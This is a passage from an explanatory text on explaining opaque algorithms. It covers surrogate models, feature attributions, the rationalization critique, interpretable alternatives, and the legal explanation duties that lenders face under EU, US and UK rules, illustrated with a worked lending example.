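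Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A second language model described what activates each autoencoder unit, then used the description to judge whether marked words in new texts activated that unit. For the larger models, descriptions of units from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

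The random copies still passed on patterns in the text, but their units mostly responded to single words. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words. The standard score did not capture this difference because it measures whether a description predicts when a unit is active, which is possible even if the unit reflects nothing the model has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. Versions with partly random units scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. But in one version, each unit could still turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. That leaves considerable room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a good score for this version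 is weaker evidence against autoencoders than a good score for a completely random one.

### Predicting outputs from an explanation

An explanation can pass these checks and still be useless to the people who read it. To test its usefulness, a researcher can show the explanation to one group but not another, and ask both to predict the algorithm's output on new cases. The explanation helps if the first group does better. In a variant of this test, the researcher shows both groups a case and its output, changes one feature, and asks whether the output will change.

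If f is right about 80 applicants in every 100, as before, someone who judges borrowers perfectly but knows nothing about f will predict 80 of its decisions correctly. A fair test therefore needs plenty of cases on which f is wrong, because only those cases distinguish knowledge of f from knowledge of lending. The researcher should also explain one set of cases and test on another. If people can see the attribution for the case they are predicting, its size may reveal f's decision.

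Some explanations limit how accurately anyone can predict an algorithm's decisions. The lender and the rival from the discussion of Shapley values have the same baseline and the same attributions, but they make different decisions about applicants who have only a steady income. People who see only the baseline and attributions have to give the same answers for both lenders. They can be right about three of the four types of applicant for both lenders, but about the fourth for only one, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 87.5 percent. The steady-income rule would let them predict all of the lender's decisions, so if they still did badly on a test, that would show that the problem was how the rule was presented.

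Researchers often measure something other than whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's output. In their experiment with wolves and huskies, Ribeiro and colleagues recorded whether students trusted the classifier and whether they mentioned snow. Spotting a bad model is useful, but it does not require predicting what the model will do with a particular photograph. In other studies, such as Heap and colleagues', a language model replaces the human reader. This makes it practical to test thousands of explanations, but a language model may be able to use a description that would not help a loan applicant.

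Researchers can also make the predictions themselves. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. The training strings fit two rules. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. Only strings such as ")(" distinguish the rules, and the training data contained none. All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but they differed in how they treated the new ones.

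Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that tracked nesting errors in familiar strings. Models with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. The attention pattern therefore helped predict decisions on untested inputs, even though it returns no decisions itself. A similar pattern allowed the same kind of prediction in 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

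The pattern could predict a behaviour without causing it. When Li and colleagues forced the bracket models to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of error-tracking head became worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, but models with another type became better. The second type of head had therefore hindered the models from applying the rule, even though its presence predicted that they would. On familiar strings, the intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average, so a removal test confined to those strings would have missed both effects. Li and colleagues could discover what the pattern predicted because they had hundreds of models to compare, whereas someone explaining a single lender's algorithm usually has only one.

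## Whether a proxy that did not make the decision can explain it

Li and colleagues found an attention pattern that predicted a model's behaviour without causing it. Critics of post hoc explanation think most proxies also predict decisions without causing them. When a refused applicant asks for a reason, the algorithm f has already made the decision, and the lender answers using a proxy that had no part in it. The critics call such an answer a *rationalization*, an account that fits the decision but does not describe what produced it.

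### The rationalization objection

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

- The proxy computes something different from the target algorithm.
- The proxy sometimes disagrees with the target.
- A proxy that computes something different and sometimes disagrees cannot give the real reasons for the target's decisions.
- Therefore, the proxy cannot explain those decisions.

A tree with 15 questions does not work like a neural network, and even TREPAN's best trees disagreed with their networks on about 4 percent of cases. For most surrogate models, nobody disputes facts like these, but people disagree about whether they prevent the tree from explaining the network.

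*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) contains the best-known version of the argument against surrogates. Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, while any other surrogate is wrong about the original for some inputs. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, she argues, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, so people can't trust the explanations, and therefore can't trust the original either.

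The steady-income rule is a perfect surrogate for f's decisions, so a lender that only approves or refuses applicants has no obvious reason to keep f. A lender that also sets interest rates by score would still need f. A local proxy can be perfect without being able to replace f, as 0.2 + 0.1b is for applicants without a steady income. A regulator with a perfect surrogate couldn't make the lender use it, and f would still have made last year's decisions.

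The argument about 90 percent agreement conflates matching decisions with explaining them correctly. The lender knows what f decided, so it can see when a surrogate disagrees with f about an applicant and look for a better explanation. A worse error can go unnoticed when the two agree. The address rule matches f's decision for every applicant on file but gives a false reason every time.

Rudin considers this the more important problem, and her example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that race may matter only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If the true effect of age is a curve, a straight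 line captures only part of it, and a feature correlated with age can account for the rest. ProPublica's model could then give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it.

Rudin suggests calling the results of surrogate models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Those terms are fair for a surrogate fitted only to past cases. An analyst who can query the algorithm learns more than a trend, because changing only one feature shows whether that feature affects the output.

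### The charge of insincerity

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" and compare them to fool's gold, because people come away thinking they understand a decision when they don't.

In one analogy, Babic and Cohen compare an explanation algorithm to a court clerk. A judge denies a defendant parole, and the defendant asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The defendant has no diploma, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The clerk might equally have noticed that everyone who got parole was wearing a blue T-shirt. Babic and Cohen argue that an explanation algorithm cannot distinguish between these two accounts, because both may fit the decisions equally well.

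The analogy fits a surrogate built only from past records better than it fits LIME. LIME queries the target thousands of times with parts of the input changed, but the clerk can't ask the judge to decide the same case again with a diploma added. The effects of diplomas and T-shirts can be told apart once the cases tried include one without the other. One query about a southern applicant with a steady income would be enough to rule out the address rule.

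Querying does not completely solve the problem, because the answer still depends on which changes the analyst tries. In Burger's experiment, using LIME's own perturbations usually produced a different top feature than using real records. A lender would therefore not know enough to give either feature as *the* reason.

Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that admits students by undergraduate grades and LSAT scores. A neural network separates admissible from inadmissible students with a curved boundary, and the school explains it with a straight line that follows the curve closely for average applicants. At an LSAT score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires about 3.4, so a student who relied on the line would be badly misled. To explain another student's rejection, the school has to draw a different line, and neither line gives the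 right decision for both students. If the students compare explanations, they will conclude that the school was insincere with at least one of them.

That conclusion follows only if the school presented each line as its admission rule. Two local explanations can differ and both be true. Under the same algorithm, low debt is worth 0.1 to an applicant without a steady income and 0.3 to one with it. The student with the high test score has a better complaint, because she wants to know about grades far from those of the applicants for whom the line was accurate. She would do better to give the network itself the grades she hopes to earn. Babic and Cohen do not oppose letting people do this, though they think the benefits are limited.

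Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, restate the charge using a distinction from philosophy. A *motivating reason* is what actually moved someone to act, and a *normative reason* is one that would justify the act. They argue that post hoc methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. They describe LIME as building a linear model that would also have refused the applicant. LIME does not guarantee even this, because its weighted fit can predict a different outcome for the case it explains.

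Babic and colleagues propose justifying algorithms instead of explaining them, by showing that their benefits and harms are distributed in an ethically acceptable way. They point out that people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. The comparison is useful for a regulator deciding whether to permit an algorithm. It is less useful for a refused applicant who suspects that the lender recorded their income wrongly, because even an excellent justification of the lending policy wouldn't tell them whether the refusal depended on that entry.

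### Idealizations and deceptive explanations

Scientists often use models they know to be false to explain things. The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as if they never interacted, and it still helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. The philosopher Fleisher argued in 2022 that surrogate models can work the same way. If so, a surrogate may compute something different from its target, and sometimes be wrong about it, and still help explain it.

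Fleisher named three signs that a misrepresentation is a useful *idealization* rather than a mistake. It makes the model simple enough to grasp. It shows what makes no difference, for example by setting the effect of molecular interactions to zero. And it can leave out some real influences so that people can see the one they are interested in. For example, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population reproducing asexually to explain why vampire bats share food. Both assumptions omit things that matter to real bats, but they isolate the long-run advantage of sharing.

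LIME's surrogates show all three signs. They are short weighted sums, they give zero weight to the features they leave out, and they concentrate on small changes to one case. But a zero weight in LIME doesn't show that a feature hardly matters. LIME keeps a fixed number of features, so a feature gets zero whenever enough others rank above it, even if it affects the score. Physicists, by contrast, can leave out molecular interactions because they have worked out when the interactions hardly matter.

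Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates an idealization from a deceptive explanation. She compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM modelled nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the 5-kilometre limit was later dropped. Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain why the nitrogen model is unacceptable.

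Sullivan takes her test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, by which a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to what is being explained. Physicists can check whether the ideal gas law passes this test by adding correction terms for the interactions between molecules. These terms become vanishingly small at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure they do not, so physicists use a different law.

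By this test, the steady-income rule is an idealization when it is used to explain f's decisions. It ignores debt, which is harmless because debt never changes a decision at the current threshold. When the rule is used to explain f's scores, however, leaving out debt is a serious distortion, and the rule is a deception. At a threshold of 0.7, it would be misleading about decisions too.

The two accounts differ about the linear fit, 0.15 + 0.5a + 0.2b, which omits the interaction between income and debt. Fleisher's third sign allows a model to omit a real influence when people want to see something else, such as the average effect of each feature. Sullivan's test does not allow this in an explanation of the scores, because the interaction affects them. Her test seems better for an applicant, who may not know what the lender has left out, unlike a statistician who asked for average effects.

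Sullivan concludes that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would reverse a decision, are subject to this kind of failure. This is compatible with most of Fleisher's claims. Fleisher conceded that current methods often contradict one another and that people can manipulate them, and argued only that good post hoc explanations are possible in principle. Explanations can also deceive without anyone intending them to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, attributes some deceptive explanations to technical limitations, human biases and the priorities of organisations.

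*Position* defends post hoc methods in scientific research on similar grounds. It asks for "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits stated in the explanation, and excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution. It also points out that people trust human experts, who often reconstruct their reasoning after the fact. But an expert's good record is a reason to trust the expert's decisions, not the reconstructed reasoning, so the comparison supports trusting the opaque algorithm more than it supports believing its proxy.

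### Surrogates as toy models

Páez defends simple surrogates without calling them idealizations. Some idealizations are temporary, and scientists remove them when they have better computers or mathematics. A surrogate can't develop in this way, because removing all its simplifications would turn it back into the opaque model. Other idealizations keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez argues that surrogates don't do this either, since several equally accurate ones may use different features, with no ground truth for choosing between them.

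Páez compares surrogates to the toy models used in science, whose value depends on what people can do with them. On this view, understanding an algorithm means being able to infer what it would do if things were different, and to use that knowledge. A surrogate is good if it gives people this ability. He sets two conditions: the surrogate must approximate the target's performance reasonably well, and researchers must test with real users whether people can interpret it.

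Páez's claim that nothing can settle which features are right is true when analysts have only past decisions, but too strong when they can query the algorithm, because they can then find the address rule.

His standard can keep out rationalizations if researchers test people on changed cases. If a broker believes the address rule, the broker's predictions will be correct as long as every client fits the pattern in the files. But the broker would advise a refused client to move north, and f would refuse the client again. A test that used only ordinary cases would count this broker as understanding f.

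Researchers seldom run such tests. Páez cites a 2021 survey that found user studies in only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations. Bastani and colleagues tested their decision tree for predicting diabetes, and participants answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. The tree was the better of the two surrogates, but this comparison doesn't show how much people would have understood without either.

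An explanation also has to be useful for the right purpose. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI system helped people classify texts. All three kinds of explanation helped people judge more accurately whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Explanations did not help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, and most of the explanations for that task added almost nothing to what people could already work out. Both experiments measured whether people were right about the texts, but an explanation could help someone spot a fake review and still give a false picture of the algorithm.

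*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the two ways an explanation can fail. It can be faithful to the model but impossible for anyone to use, or it can be user-friendly but have little connection to what the model did. Páez's condition about user studies guards against the first failure, and his condition about performance against the second.

### Proxies with no decisions to get wrong

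Páez's argument, like most of this debate, concerns surrogate models. A feature-importance measure also computes something different from the target algorithm, but it can't predict the target's decisions incorrectly because it doesn't predict them. The scores of 0.5 for income and 0.2 for low debt, for example, don't specify a decision about anyone.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) lists the idea that explanation methods can be wrong among the field's misconceptions. It argues that each method describes one formal aspect of a model, and that other aspects need other methods. An *estimate* of an importance score can be wrong, for instance because the analyst used too few samples, but the error is its distance from the exact score, not from a decision.

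Rudin's dilemma does not apply to these importance measures. A perfect surrogate might replace its target, but an importance measure can be exactly right without making the target unnecessary, because it does not produce decisions.

Babic and Cohen extend the charge of insincerity to SHAP, arguing that it, too, only approximates the target near one case. Whether this is fair depends on how people use the numbers. The lender's Shapley values divide the difference between two scores exactly, but they are only approximate when used as a formula for scoring new applicants.

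Exact numbers can still lead to a false reason. Take the refused applicant with neither advantage, whose score of 0.2 is 0.3 below the average of 0.5. If the analyst fills in missing features from all applicants, the Shapley values are

no steady income: ½ × [(0.25 − 0.5) + (0.2 − 0.4)] = −0.225

high debt: ½ × [(0.4 − 0.5) + (0.2 − 0.25)] = −0.075

Here 0.25 is the average score of applicants without a steady income, and 0.4 is the average for applicants with high debt. Suppose the lender writes, "We refused you because you have no steady income and your debt is high." The claim about debt is false, because paying off the debt would not have changed the refusal. Both averages are correct, but they describe the score and don't show what would have changed the decision.

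Importance measures alone do not give a reason for a decision, because algorithms that decide differently can have the same importance measures. This objection applies to particular sentences in a report, and the lender can meet it by claiming less or by running another query. For example, it could write that high debt lowered the score, or test whether low debt would have changed the decision.

Readers can make the same mistake with saliency maps. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Each may correctly show which part of the image mattered, but neither can explain why the network chose one label over the other.

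The replies to the objection also change when the proxy is an importance measure. Fleisher's defence of useful falsehoods is unnecessary for an exact average, which misrepresents nothing. Sullivan's test still applies to the message people take away. For example, a bar for high debt in a chart headed "Why we refused you" draws attention to something that made no difference. By Páez's standard, importance numbers do poorly on their own. An applicant who learns that lacking a steady income contributed −0.225 still doesn't know whether getting one would lead to approval, but could see that immediately from the steady-income rule. Páez argues more generally that explanations of single outputs give only piecemeal correlations until people have some grasp of how the whole model behaves.

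### Letting an interpretable model decide

Rudin proposes making the decisions with an inherently interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one. This removes the need to ask whether a proxy is faithful, but leaves open how much accuracy is lost.

Her main example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS derived from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the list had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the same data.

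Short rules also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1 percent chance of entering each answer incorrectly, the chance of at least one error in a questionnaire with 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. With three answers, it is about 3 percent.

The comparison shows that COMPAS, a secret tool, was no more accurate than a public one. But COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin writes that its documentation suggests the tool would be interpretable if the company published it. Other comparisons test simple models against complicated ones.

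| Task | Simple model | Opaque model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial, 165,000 cases (2017) | Checklist of two features | Random forests using 64 features | About equal |
| Stroke risk (2015) | Short list of if-then rules | Random forest | Rules "not substantially worse" |
| Heart disease (1996) | Tree grown from recorded outcomes | Neural network | 71.0% against 84.5% correct |
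| Heart disease (1996) | TREPAN's tree, grown from the network's answers | The same network | 81.8% against 84.5% correct |
| Medical insurance costs (2025) | Linear model | Neural network | R² of 0.78 against 0.87 |

The bail and stroke results, from Páez's review, support Rudin's claim that simple models often do as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful features. In the last row, from Eshbaugh's study, the simple model does worse. A small tree or an additive model might narrow the gap, but the lender would have to build one to find out.

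On the heart disease data, TREPAN's tree, which learned from the network, avoided most of the standard tree's loss of accuracy. An opaque model may therefore be worth training even if it is never used to decide a case. Rudin accepts a similar use for opaque models, as a benchmark for what a simple model should achieve.

She also argues that comparisons on a fixed data set can make interpretable models look worse than they are. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other on the same data. Her team gained much more by reading its models, correcting problems in the data and starting again. The most accurate predictors it found were simple.

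Building a good simple model takes more work than building an opaque one. Finding the best short list of rules is hard in general, although CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* says opaque models are popular partly because they require little effort. Some researchers decide in advance that the extra work is worthwhile. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* considers only rules with fewer than ten steps for assessing children with torso injuries, so that doctors can apply them on the spot. It also uses permutation importance, but not as a substitute for a readable model.

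The case for replacing opaque models with simple ones is weakest for images and text. Babic and colleagues say that simple models are difficult to build for such data, and that sometimes no simple model may perform as well. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that interpretable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model, but that was before lenders could use a language model to read an applicant's letter.

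A short list of rules cannot process a letter directly, but the lender could have the language model extract the applicant's income and debt from it, and then apply a simple rule to those two facts. The extraction would still be opaque, but the applicant could check the extracted figures, which is much easier than checking how a language model weighed a whole letter. The lender would lose whatever else in the letter helped to predict repayment.

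Rudin considers two policies for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid opaque models wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says an organisation that wants to use an opaque model should have to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy, and predicts that this would rule out almost all opaque models for such decisions. This would be very hard to prove, because failing to find an accurate interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists. Rudin's weaker policy would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A regulator could then see how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on the lender's own applicants, instead of inferring it from studies of bail or heart disease.

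Even an interpretable model's decisions are not always easy to explain. *No silver bullet* points out that explanations read directly from a decision tree can contain many redundant conditions. Suppose the lender replaces f with a tree that checks debt first and income second, and approves everyone with a steady income. One path through the tree is "low debt, steady income, approve", although the debt makes no difference. Finding the real reason requires checking which conditions can be dropped without changing the decision. For decision trees and lists of rules, a computer can do this efficiently, and the result is exact because it comes from the model that made the decision.

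## Giving the explanation to the person affected

A lender that keeps using its opaque algorithm f still has to explain its decisions to the people it refuses, and in many places the law sets minimum requirements for the explanation. These laws require reasons or an account of the logic, and the lender has to work out whether a proxy can supply them.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

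The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in most cases can also give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Lawyers argued for years about whether these rules gave people a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that they do.

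An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the actual assessment had produced the opposite result, so the agency had in effect given CK a proxy that did not match its target on her own application.

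The Court held that people in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. However complex the procedure is, the explanation has to be concise and intelligible and let them understand which of their data went into the decision. If the actual assessment and the "equal weighting" gave different results, the agency had to explain why.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check for consistency. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a simpler explanation of how far a change in her data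 would have led to a different result.

The Court did not rule on surrogate models, but its reasoning bears on them. A bare formula is not enough, so somebody has to simplify it, and the simplification has to describe accurately what the agency did. The address rule from the lender example would fail. It matches every decision on file, but giving it to applicants would imply that the lender used their address, which f ignores. The steady-income rule is better but probably also falls short on its own, because it leaves out debt, which f also uses to compute the score. The lender could fix this by adding a sentence about debt. The lender needs no surrogate to explain how a change in the data would have altered the result, since it can run the changed application through f.

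Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. With the company's information, an authority could compare a proxy with the algorithm it approximates, even where the person affected can't.

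### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under the current text, reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can ask an organisation to explain clearly what part an AI system played in a decision about them and what the decision was mainly based on. The right covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

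Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone, so Article 86 will probably matter most when a loan officer sees f's score and then makes the final decision. In that case a proxy for f can help explain the score, but the lender also has to explain how the officer used it.

It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left that date and Article 86 unchanged, but postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk. One can argue that applicants have had the right since August 2026, or that it has no effect until a system can legally count as high-risk.

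The amending law also seems to exempt private lenders whose systems are in use before the later date, unless they significantly change the design after that date. A lender that makes no such change to f might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

For now the GDPR is the safer basis for a request, although it may change too. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* in August that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament, and that the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft.

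### Specific reasons under American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, the lender must disclose the actual reasons and can't omit a principal one, but in practice notices list no more than four. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

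Since 1985, the official commentary on Regulation B has suggested two ways to find the reasons for denying credit. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who only just passed.

Both assume a scorecard that awards points for each factor separately. In the lender's f, the value of low debt depends on income, so the factors have no separate points. The lender would have to take them from a proxy such as the linear fit, 0.15 + 0.5a + 0.2b. The applicants who only just pass are those with a steady income and high debt.

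| Refused applicant | Points relative to all applicants | Points relative to those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt only | Income −0.25, debt +0.10 | Income −0.50, debt +0.20 |
| Neither | Income −0.25, debt −0.10 | Income −0.50, debt 0 |

For the applicant with low debt, both methods produce income as the only reason. For the applicant with neither advantage, the first method also produces debt, although lower debt would not have changed the refusal. A lender can therefore follow a suggested method and still name a factor that made no difference to the decision.

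The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a footnote, it noted that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, and the CFPB warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to pick a reason from the official sample form unless it was the actual reason.

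Neither circular is in force. The Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025 and lists them on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day while it reviewed its guidance. The Bureau said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

Lenders still owe applicants the actual reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal the law it interprets. They no longer have the Bureau's position on whether an approximation is good enough to identify those reasons, but a cautious lender would validate its proxy anyway.

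### The UK regulator on surrogate models

The ICO has discussed surrogate models more directly in the annexe to its guidance on explaining AI decisions. As of April 2024, it listed them among "supplementary" strategies and recommended them mainly for diagnosing and improving models and exposing bias. It warned that a surrogate has to be simple enough for people to understand but complex enough to represent the whole of the original, and said this trade-off seemed unavoidable.

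The ICO suggests R² as a good measure of how well the surrogate approximates the original. This is a reasonable first check, but a surrogate with a high overall R² can still match the original poorly for a minority of people. Someone writing to a refused applicant therefore needs to know how well the surrogate does for people like that applicant.

The annexe also lists limits of other methods, including LIME's sensitivity to the choice of neighbourhood and SHAP's assumption that features are independent. Statements about what would have changed the result can seem arbitrary when many different changes would have worked, and they may miss harmful interactions hidden in the model. The ICO recommends using these statements with other kinds of explanation.

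This guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions. Before relying on it, a lender should check whether the ICO has published a newer version.

### What a notice assumes when it names a feature

An American notice of reasons and a European statement about changed data both list only a few features. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions* that choosing those features involves assumptions that lenders seldom notice or defend. One is that an applicant can change a listed feature without anything else changing.

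Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and eight points for each year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 72 points. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in the same job for three years gets 40 + 24 = 64 points. The lender tells the applicant, "If you had earned $8,000 more, we would have approved your loan."

The statement is true. But if the applicant moves to a new job that pays $48,000, their time in the job falls to zero and they have 48 points, far fewer than before. If they instead stay for six months and get a $4,000 raise, they have 44 + 28 = 72 points and get the loan. The notice was misleading in both cases because it didn't mention that time in the job counts.

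The lender could also have written, "If you had been in your job for one more year, we would have approved your loan." Lenders usually want to name the smallest sufficient change, so they need an exchange rate between dollars and years. If $5,000 counts as one year, the extra $8,000 is worth 1.6 years, and one more year in the job is the smaller change. If $10,000 counts as one year, the $8,000 is worth 0.8 years, and the lender would name income. Lenders generally derive the rate from how widely each feature varies in their data, which doesn't show which change would be easier for this applicant.

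Other assumptions concern the model. If the score doesn't rise steadily with a feature, an applicant who gets only partway to the suggested value may end up worse off. When a lender offers different interest rates, the changes that would earn an applicant an expensive loan may not earn them a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could describe the changes needed for whichever loan is most profitable. They also discuss Wachter and colleagues' proposal to treat such statements as promises, requiring the lender to approve anyone who makes the suggested changes, even if it has since changed its model.

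A lender can mislead people by selecting among true statements. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that tells a woman it would have approved her with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. It deliberately doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she were a man. A fidelity test would not reveal the problem, because what the lender told her describes the model correctly.

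A list of principal reasons might have been more useful to the applicant, since it is supposed to include the factors that counted most, whether or not she could change them. Barocas and colleagues distinguish justifying a decision, which is the purpose of such a list, from helping someone get a different result next time. A notice written for one purpose can serve the other badly. Listing more features, or letting applicants try out changes themselves, would serve both purposes but would eventually reveal the model, which many lenders want to keep secret.

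### Two notices for one applicant

Take the first lender's applicant who has low debt but no steady income. Their score is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. The lender has the one-question tree, "approve if the applicant has a steady income", which matches all of f's decisions. From this it could write:

> We refused your application because it showed no steady income. If it had shown a steady income and everything else had been the same, we would have approved it. We also used your debt to calculate your score, but it did not affect this decision.

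The tree supplies the first two sentences. The third has to come from f, because the tree doesn't contain debt.

The applicant learns from the notice what would have changed the result, but not the score or the fact that low debt raised it from 0.2 to 0.3. An applicant who concludes that debt is unimportant might borrow elsewhere. If the lender then raised its threshold to 0.7, it would refuse them even if they had a steady income. The lender should therefore add that the notice describes its current rules and is not a promise.

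The lender could instead start from Shapley values. If it fills in missing features from all applicants, the average score is 0.5 and the values are

no steady income: ½ × [(0.25 − 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.6)] = −0.275

low debt: ½ × [(0.6 − 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.25)] = 0.075

It could then truthfully write:

> Your score was 0.3, and the average is 0.5. By our method of dividing the difference, having no steady income counted 0.275 against you, and having low debt counted 0.075 in your favour.

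Unlike the first notice, this one includes the score and lists the applicant's low debt as a point in their favor. But it omits the threshold and the score the applicant would have had with a steady income. A reader who added the 0.275 income penalty back to the score of 0.3 would expect 0.575, but the correct figure is 0.9.

Some algorithms would produce the same numbers even though a steady income would not have got the applicant approved. Suppose another lender approves only scores of 0.8 or more, and gives 0.05 to applicants with neither a steady income nor low debt, 0.9 to those with only a steady income, 0.3 to those with only low debt and 0.75 to those with both. The second notice would be identical, but a steady income would raise the applicant's score only from 0.3 to 0.75, so they would still be refused.

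| Notice | What it leaves out | Does it tell the applicant what would change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| From the tree | The score, and how low debt affected it | Yes |
| From the Shapley values | The threshold, and the score with a steady income | No |
| "Principal reason: income" | Whether income was too low or too irregular, and everything about debt | No |

The last row is the kind of short reason that American lenders may give. Either proxy could have produced it. A careless lender could get the reasons wrong by ranking the Shapley values by size and ignoring their signs. It would then list debt as a second reason for the refusal, even though the applicant's low debt had counted in their favour.

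With a real algorithm, the tree would sometimes be wrong, and a lender that copied its notices from the tree would sometimes give false reasons. The lender can avoid this by using the tree only to suggest which entry to change, then running the original application and a copy that shows a steady income through f before sending the letter. If f refuses the original and approves the copy, the sentence about what would have changed the result is true of f itself, and the objection that it is only a rationalization no longer applies.
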